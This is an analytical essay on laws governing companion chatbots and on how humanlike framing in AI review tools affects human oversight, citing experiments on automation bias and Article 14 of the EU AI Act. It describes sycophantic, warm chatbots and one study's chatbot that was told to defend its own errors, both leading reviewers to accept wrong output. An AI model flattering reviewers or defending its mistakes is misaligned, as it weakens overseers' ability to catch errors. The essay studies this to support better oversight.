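Connecticut's law comes close to banning companion chatbots for minors in some cases. Most states require companies to take reasonable steps to prevent certain outputs, but Connecticut forbids them from offering a companion chatbot to minors if they could reasonably foresee that it is capable of certain harmful interactions. Since a chatbot built on a general language model can produce a wide range of outputs, a company may find it safer to exclude minors than to prove that its safeguards always work.

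Excluding a group reduces the number of people who can become dependent, without changing how the product affects everyone else. Suppose 200 of the 1,000 users in the earlier example are minors, and they are as likely as adults to be susceptible. Excluding them would reduce the number who eventually become dependent from 300 to 240. If minors are more likely to be susceptible, the reduction would be larger. But minors can start using the product when they turn 18, so excluding them may only postpone some cases. It is an open question whether they would be less likely to become dependent by then.

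The evidence on minors is especially thin, although most of the laws focus on them. The four-week trials recruited adults, and Freire and colleagues describe long-term evidence on adolescents as limited. Teenagers' posts about struggling to stop show that some have a problem, but not how many or which features caused it. Protecting minors first still makes sense because they have less experience and their parents can't watch every conversation. But most of these laws offer a lonely adult who talks to a companion app every evening little beyond a notice and a crisis protocol. China adds some protection for elderly users, including prominent risk warnings and guidance on healthy use.

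A company has to find out which users are minors before it can apply special rules to them. New York lets a company provide the restricted features only to users who are not known minors and whose age it has checked with an approved method. The company may take a user's word that they are a minor, but not that they are an adult. It must offer more than one way to check age, including one that doesn't need government identification or lets the user stay anonymous to the company. Adults who decline the check will get the version designed for children.

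The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, an American think tank, opposes much of this approach. In *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn't) Address Chatbot Safety for Children*, Ambrose (2026) argues that lawmakers are reusing ideas from social media that will cut children off from useful tools and inconvenience adults. Ambrose opposes age checks for all users, bans for all minors, mandatory time limits, reliance on warning labels, and rules that "scapegoat" sycophancy, and also objects to describing heavy use as addiction.

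As an alternative to universal age checks, Ambrose suggests an optional "child flag" that parents set once on a device and that apps must check for. Adults wouldn't have to prove their age to every chatbot company, but the flag wouldn't help a child whose parents never set it. New York's law covers that child by default, but it subjects adults to age checks. Ambrose also favours time limits when parents choose them, so part of the disagreement with laws such as California's is about who should decide.

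The objection to blaming sycophancy is harder to accept. Validation was the only feature that clearly separated the young adults who called themselves dependent from the others, and in Kirk's trial the warmer settings were also more sycophantic. Neither result proves that sycophancy causes dependence, but it is at least as plausible a cause as a human name or a voice. The warning about losing useful support is more convincing. Freire and colleagues note reports of short-term relief from loneliness and a chance for self-expression, and a child with nobody else to talk to may lose both under a ban.

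### Exemptions for work and narrow tools

New York's law has a much wider scope than China's. It covers any generative AI system that communicates in ordinary language and "provides ongoing, adaptive responses to user inputs", including general assistants, whether or not the company sells it as a companion. Shi and colleagues argue that people drift into emotional use while asking for help with tasks such as writing an email. If they are right, it makes sense to include general assistants. China excludes work assistants, customer service, question-answering, education and research when they don't involve ongoing emotional interaction.

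The Business Council of New York State's *S.9051 (Gonzalez) / A.10379A (Bores)* objected that an earlier draft would cover homework tools, coding assistants and corporate software that pose none of the harms of companion apps. The final law does not apply to an AI system that a company makes available solely for one of these purposes:

- **Customer service**, or strictly providing information about a business's products, services or customer accounts, provided that the system can't respond on other topics.
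- **"Efficiency improvements or research or technical assistance"**, again provided that the system is "unable to respond on topics outside of the specified purpose".
- **"Internal purposes or employee productivity"**, for any system used by a business entity. This exemption has no condition about topics.

A coding assistant for the public is therefore exempt only if it can't discuss anything outside its specified purpose. If users can also ask it about a break-up, its maker has to follow the rules on emotion, opinions and memory for minors and anyone whose age the maker hasn't checked. Many coding assistants run on general models that can discuss almost anything, so their makers would have to restrict them to their specified purpose, check users' ages or remove the listed features.

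The rules don't cover the same assistant if a company uses it only internally. An employer can give its staff an AI that flatters them, tells them it worries about them and remembers their troubles for months, even if one of them is 17. Every state companion law that Tobey and colleagues counted, except Hawaii's, also exempts business or other narrow uses. These exemptions may be reasonable in laws about emotional dependence, but they leave employers free to use warm, humanlike systems for work in which accepting a wrong answer could cause harm.

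## Humanlike framing in tools for overseeing AI

Suppose an insurer's AI drafts a decision on every claim, and a reviewer named Priya must approve each draft before it goes out. Her oversight tool might show only the draft and the customer's documents side by side, with buttons to approve, change or stop the draft. It might also include a second AI that explains the draft and answers her questions. Either way, her job is to catch errors in the drafts. A companion app can succeed if people enjoy using it, but Priya could enjoy using her tool and still miss the errors, which would make her review pointless.

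Overreliance is the main danger in oversight. Emotional dependence matters less, unless fondness for an AI makes a reviewer slower to reject its work. Developers can add humanlike cues to the AI that drafts the work, the AI that helps check it, or both.

### Automation bias and Article 14

Automation bias is the habit of accepting a machine's output without checking it. It can lead Priya to approve a wrong draft because the AI recommended it, or to overlook a problem because the AI did not flag it. An assistant that helps with the checking may make her more likely to overlook problems, because she may stop looking for anything it doesn't mention. Professional training does not prevent automation bias. Ibrahim and colleagues cite lawyers who submitted a court brief containing six cases that a language model had invented.

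The European Union's AI Act addresses this problem in Article 14, on human oversight. The current text, in the European Commission's *Article 14*, requires providers to design "high-risk" AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. The people responsible for oversight must be able to:

- understand what the system can and can't do, and watch for malfunctions
- remain aware of automation bias
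- interpret the output correctly
- disregard, override or reverse the output
- halt the system safely with a stop button or something similar.

When a system identifies someone remotely from their face or other biometric data, two competent people must separately confirm the match before anyone acts on it. Law enforcement and border control can be exempt from this requirement.

None of this applies yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) moved the start to 2 December 2027 for the high-risk uses the Act lists, such as hiring and credit scoring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. Late technical standards were one reason for the change. Systems on the market by then will have to comply only if their design changes significantly, although those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030.

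Article 14 doesn't mention names, voices or warmth, but a regulator could argue that a chatty, affectionate interface is not one of the "appropriate human-machine interface tools" it requires. The duty about automation bias is limited because it concerns only awareness. Priya can understand automation bias and still approve the fortieth draft of the afternoon without reading it. New York's law restricts humanlike cues but exempts systems that businesses use internally.

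### What faster reliance costs

Suppose Priya meets 50 wrong drafts a week, and the share she accepts unchecked after t weeks is

0.6(1 − e^(−kt))

She begins by checking everything and ends up letting 60% of the errors through, which is 30 a week. Over T weeks, the total that passes is

30 × (T − (1 − e^(−kT)) ÷ k)

The part after the minus sign is her early vigilance, measured in weeks. In the long run it approaches 1 ÷ k, so she saves two weeks' worth of errors if k is 0.5 and one week's worth if k is 1. A design that doubles the rate from 0.5 to 1 therefore adds at most 30 errors, the equivalent of one week of full reliance, however long she stays in the job.

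| Design | Ceiling | Rate per week | Errors passed in 8 weeks | Errors passed in a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 0.6 | 0.5 | 181 | 1,500 |
| Faster reliance | 0.6 | 1.0 | 210 | 1,530 |
| Higher ceiling | 0.7 | 0.5 | 211 | 1,750 |

After eight weeks, an audit could not distinguish the design that speeds up reliance from the one that raises its ceiling. After a year, 30 more errors have gotten through with the first design than with the plain one, and 250 more with the second. With the higher ceiling, up to five extra errors continue to get through each week for as long as Priya does the work.

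The limit of 30 extra errors applies to one reviewer who starts once. A company with 200 reviewers could pass up to 6,000 extra errors, and each new recruit could add up to 30 more. That many errors may be tolerable when they are spelling mistakes in letters, but not when they are wrongly refused cancer treatments.

The speed at which people come to rely on an AI matters most if their reliance becomes established while the company is still learning how the AI fails. Suppose Priya gets training on the AI's weak points after two weeks. By then she accepts 38% of wrong drafts if her reliance grows at the slower rate and 52% if it grows at the faster one. If an established habit is harder to break than a new one, the same training will help her less with the faster design.

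A pilot can also mislead the company. Over four weeks, Priya meets 200 wrong drafts. She catches about 132 if she comes to depend on the AI at the slower rate, but only 109 at the faster one. A manager who counts the errors reviewers report would conclude that the second AI is more accurate, when Priya is only checking it less. If the manager then removes a second check, the company loses that protection permanently, even though the difference in speed was temporary. The company can avoid this by planting known errors and counting how many reviewers find.

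### Experiments with people who check AI's work

None of the experiments below varied humanlike cues in an oversight tool that people use in their jobs. The closest one changed only what reviewers were told about who wrote a document. In *Putting AI on the Org Chart*, Wiles, Hsu and colleagues (2026) gave 1,261 managers in human resources and finance five job descriptions or budget documents containing deliberate errors. According to HRD's *The hidden cost of calling your AI agent an employee*, the documents were the same across groups, but one group read that an AI tool had produced them, another that they came from an AI employee named ALEX-3, and a third that they came from a human employee named Alex.

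Across all the managers, calling the AI an employee instead of a tool had no statistically significant effect on any main outcome. But among the 23% whose employers already list AI agents on charts of staff or workflow, managers caught 16% fewer errors under the employee label. This was a drop of 7 percentage points, which implies a fall from about 44% of errors to 37%. These managers also assigned about 9 points less of the responsibility to themselves and 8 points more to the AI.

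BCG's *Why You Shouldn’t Treat AI Agents Like Employees* (2026) reports the fall as 18% without mentioning the subgroup, so a reader could easily take it for the average effect on all managers. The subgroup contained only about 290 people, or fewer than a hundred per label. Employers chose whether to put AI on their charts, and those that do are larger, are more often in technology or finance, and have managers who are keener on AI, so the effect may depend on something other than the chart. But Wiles and colleagues had a reason to expect the effect mainly in these companies, where managers already know the arrangement that "AI employee" describes.

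Managers in this group also asked for a second review 22 points more often, which implies a rise from about 50% to 72%. These extra reviews could make up for the errors they missed. If a second reviewer also catches 44% of errors, and managers ask for reviews regardless of how many errors they missed, the two people together catch about 56% of errors under the tool label and 57% under the employee label. If the employee label makes the second reviewer less careful too, the total falls to about 54%. In either case, the company pays for more reviewing.

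*Adding AI to the Org Chart*, from the MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy, found that managers checked work most carefully when they believed a person had done it. This complicates the idea that seeming human makes people careless. If resemblance to a person were enough to make managers less careful, they should have paid the least attention to documents attributed to Alex, the human. Perhaps managers felt free to blame ALEX-3 for its mistakes, as they might blame a colleague, without feeling the duty to supervise it that they would feel towards a junior employee. The experiment involved a single review session, so it can't show whether such carelessness grows with time.

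Another experiment varied the tool that explains an AI's decision. He, Aishwarya and Gadiraju (2025), in *Is Conversational XAI All You Need?*, had 306 people judge whether loan applicants were creditworthy, first alone and then with an AI's prediction and explanations of it. Some explored the explanations on a dashboard. Others got them through conversation, by choosing questions such as which facts had most influenced the prediction, or what was the smallest change to the application that would reverse it. The researchers also tested a conversational version that used a language model and let people type their own questions.

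The conversational version improved understanding and trust somewhat, but people overrelied on the AI with both that version and the dashboard, and the language model made the overreliance worse. Gaole He and colleagues suspect an "illusion of explanatory depth", in which people think they understand something better than they do. A fluent answer about why the AI rejected an applicant can make the rejection seem sound even when it is wrong.

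This result is a warning about adding a chatbot to an oversight tool, but it is only weak evidence about humanlike cues, because the researchers did not separately test the effect of adding a personality or stated feelings. The language model may have increased overreliance because its explanations were better written, and a well-written report with no conversation might have the same effect.

Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Indicators of Overreliance During Interaction with Conversational Language Models*, looked for signs that someone has stopped checking a chatbot's answers. They planted errors in the answers and recorded the clicks, scrolling and typing of 77 people who used the chatbot to rank survival equipment, summarise a scientific article and plan a trip to Copenhagen. People who let more errors through behaved differently from those who let fewer through.

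- **Copying.** In the trip-planning task, they copied and pasted five or six times a minute, often whole paragraphs. More careful users did so one to three times and sometimes edited the text.
- **Reading.** More careful users often read the task closely at the start. This pattern never appeared in the groups with high overreliance.
- **Going back to the chatbot.** When ranking equipment, they returned to its answer for each item. More careful users read the answer and then completed the ranking themselves.
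- **Hesitating.** Some paused for a long time, questioned the chatbot and then accepted what it told them.

The last pattern matters for conversational oversight tools. Liu and colleagues had instructed the chatbot to defend its errors, so asking it another question was not an independent check. Priya might feel that she has investigated a draft when she has only asked the AI that wrote it to defend it. The evidence on these behaviours is correlational and comes from small groups, and the study did not vary how humanlike the chatbot was. But a company could record similar signs from a reviewer's first day to help show how quickly her checking declines.

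### When a humanlike cue carries information

An AI's tone of voice can be useful if it helps a reviewer judge which answers to doubt. In *Meaningful Communication but not Superficial Anthropomorphism Facilitates Human-Automation Trust Calibration*, Carter, Loft and Visser (2023) propose the Human-Automation Trust Expectation Model (HATEM). In this model, trust is a person's confidence that she can predict when a machine will fail. A humanlike cue should therefore help only if it improves those predictions.

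They tested this with a submarine periscope simulator. Students identified 96 ships and their headings with advice from a system called SAM, which was right half the time. It was always right in clear weather and always wrong in fog. SAM appeared as either a humanoid robot or a camera lens, and spoke in one of three ways:

- in a monotone
- with rising and falling tones at random
- with a falling tone for correct information and a rising, questioning tone for whatever it had got wrong.

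The researchers measured how well people distinguished good advice from bad with a score called d′ ("d-prime"):

d′ = z(share of right advice accepted) − z(share of wrong advice accepted)

The function z converts a share into a position on a bell curve. Someone who accepts all advice, or accepts it at random, scores zero. Someone who accepts 85% of the right advice and 15% of the wrong advice scores about 2.1. With 99% and 1%, the score is about 4.7.

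| SAM's voice | Average d′ | Humanlikeness rating |
|---|---|---|
| Monotone | 2.06 | 0.93 |
| Random tones | 2.16 | 1.65 |
| Meaningful tones | 4.54 | 2.02 |

Random tones made SAM seem more human but did not help people judge its advice. Meaningful tones more than doubled the score, and only the group that heard them showed clear improvement between the first 16 ships and the last 16. The robot and the lens produced similar scores, but this is a poor test of appearance because participants did not rate the robot as more humanlike than the lens.

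The random tones didn't make people worse at rejecting bad advice either, which is reassuring for anyone who worries about a pleasant voice. But SAM's questioning tone appeared exactly when SAM was wrong, and the researchers had trained that group to recognise it. Ibrahim and colleagues point out that language models can't reliably express their own uncertainty. If an assistant sounds sure about half of its errors, its tone could lead Priya to skip the drafts she most needs to read. HATEM also implies that a warning doesn't have to sound human, so a yellow bar beside a doubtful sentence might work as well.

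HATEM also predicts that a humanlike appearance may raise expectations at first, but that experience should soon correct them. In the simulator, the students learned after every ship whether they were right. A reviewer who approves a wrong draft may never find out, or may find out only months later when a customer complains. Without such quick feedback, the early effect of a reassuring manner could last much longer.

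*Anthropomorphism on Risk Perception* reports an experiment with 1,256 people on investment advice, where people also have to decide how far to trust an AI. A friendly, conversational style raised ratings of humanlikeness by 0.29 points on a seven-point scale, a photograph of a person raised them by 0.20, and the name "David" had almost no effect. None of these cues directly changed trust.

People who saw the adviser as more humanlike trusted it more, and those who trusted its competence more thought its recommendation was less risky. This pattern was weaker among people who said they knew more about finance, and in that group, seeing the adviser as humanlike was also directly associated with higher perceived risk. Expert reviewers may therefore be harder to reassure than the public, though the experiment relied on people's own ratings of their knowledge. These links are correlations, and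 the study did not test whether anyone accepted bad advice.

The paper recommends showing competence before warmth, for example by giving the data behind a recommendation, the method's track record and the uncertainty of the result. This is good advice for an oversight tool, unless the aim is to lower perceived risk. The information should make a reviewer more worried about a bad draft and less worried about a good one, but the loan experiment shows that explanations can make people comfortable with both.

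One form of humanlike framing seems to reduce reliance. In *Framing an AI with Values Reduces AI Reliance in AI-supported Writing Tasks* (Gao, Meltzoff and colleagues, 2026), 149 people from India and the United States wrote short texts with an AI that suggested how to finish their sentences. Before writing, some saw a chart of the AI's supposed values, such as how important family, religion and work were to it. The AI contributed 36.4% of the text when people saw no chart and 23.8% when they saw the chart first. Two other versions, in which people answered questions about their own values before seeing the chart, did not significantly reduce reliance.

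Attributing values to an AI makes it sound more like a person, but it may also remind users that its suggestions aren't neutral. The finding needs to be replicated, because the statistical test appears to count each person's two texts as independent, which would make the result look more certain than it is. The texts also had no correct answers, so using fewer suggestions doesn't show that people judged them more accurately. If Priya rejected good drafts as readily as bad ones, she would rely on the AI less without checking its work any better.

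### The case for limits

Warmth doesn't help a reviewer find mistakes. When an assistant tells Priya it loves working with her, she learns nothing about the claim on her screen. Removing such remarks probably wouldn't make the tool less useful, because warmth made almost no difference to how helpful people found the AI in Kirk's four-week trial.

Rapport may also do harm. In the small experiment by Yazan and colleagues, people agreed with a warm chatbot's wrong answers more often than with a neutral one's. The finding needs confirming, but accepting wrong answers is the failure that oversight is meant to prevent. A developer who waits for certainty before removing rapport would be taking that risk for a feature that doesn't help with the main task.

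When advice gets worse, people may also lose trust in it more slowly if the adviser is humanlike. Suppose a software update causes an obvious blunder, and Priya gradually goes from accepting 60% of wrong drafts to accepting 10%. If her reliance falls at a rate of 1 a week, she passes 25 more errors than if she had adjusted at once. At half that rate, she passes 50 more. Becoming reliant sooner adds errors once for each reviewer, while slow correction could add them after every failure.

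People may also find it awkward to overrule or switch off a system that talks about its feelings. Article 14 requires that they be able to do both, but a stop button is of little use to someone who feels bad about pressing it. Such reluctance is plausible because some users feel responsible for companion chatbots, but the experiments above did not test for it in reviewers.

### The case against limits

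A ban on humanlike design could easily remove features that help reviewers. Many reviewers don't know how to read a chart of the factors behind a prediction, but they can type "Why did you ignore the second medical report?" In the loan experiment, conversation gave people a somewhat better understanding, though it did not eliminate overreliance. If staff skip a tool because it is cold or clumsy, they may miss errors that a friendlier one would have helped them find.

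People also attribute human qualities to machines that have no name or voice, such as robot vacuum cleaners, so removing these cues may change less than regulators hope. In Holbrook's drone simulation, people deferred to a plain machine almost as often as to a talking humanoid, so most of the overreliance would have remained without any social cues. Better training, fewer drafts to review per hour or a second reviewer might prevent far more errors than a rule against humanlike design.

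Some humanlike cues may even prompt people to check an AI's answers. People rarely relied on answers that began with "I'm not sure", and SAM's questioning tone helped students reject its mistakes. If developers were told to remove all humanlike language, they might cut admissions of doubt along with the compliments, and the tool would then present every answer with the same confidence.

### Which cues to keep

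These arguments mostly concern different cues, so they conflict less than they seem to. The case for limits supports removing features that build rapport, but not banning plain conversation. The case against limits mainly defends features that help a reviewer understand an output or decide where to look, and it doesn't justify small talk such as an assistant asking about Priya's weekend.

| Cue | What it tells the reviewer about the output | Sensible default |
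|---|---|---|
| Answers in ordinary language | the reasons and evidence, if the answers are accurate | keep, and test with planted errors |
| Stated doubt | where an error is likely, if the doubt matches the AI's accuracy | keep only if it does |
| Memory of earlier cases | errors the AI has made before | keep |
| Memory of the reviewer's private life | nothing | remove |
| Praise, affection and small talk | nothing | remove |
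| Human name, face or job title | usually nothing | leave out |

Some remarks, such as "I'm worried about this claim," contain both a warning for Priya and a professed feeling. "The repair bill is dated two days before the accident" is a better warning, and she can see from it what to check. Developers can usually remove the emotion without losing the information.

Names and faces are harder to decide. The name "David" had almost no effect in the investment experiment, and the label "AI employee" reduced error-catching in only one subgroup. This is too little evidence for a legal ban but enough for a developer to leave out names and faces by default, because a reviewer loses very little when her tool is called "claims checker" instead of "Alex". The case for leaving out a voice is weaker, since a voice may help someone who has to keep her eyes on a screen.

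Tools without rapport-building cues still need testing, because a plain tool may also encourage overreliance. Regulators could apply Article 14 by asking providers to show how many planted errors reviewers catch with the interface they will use, both in the first week and after several months. To measure the effect of warmth, a company could randomly assign its reviewers to a warm or a plain version of the same assistant. It should count both the correct drafts they reject and the wrong drafts they accept. It should also have someone else catch the planted errors before the drafts reach a customer.
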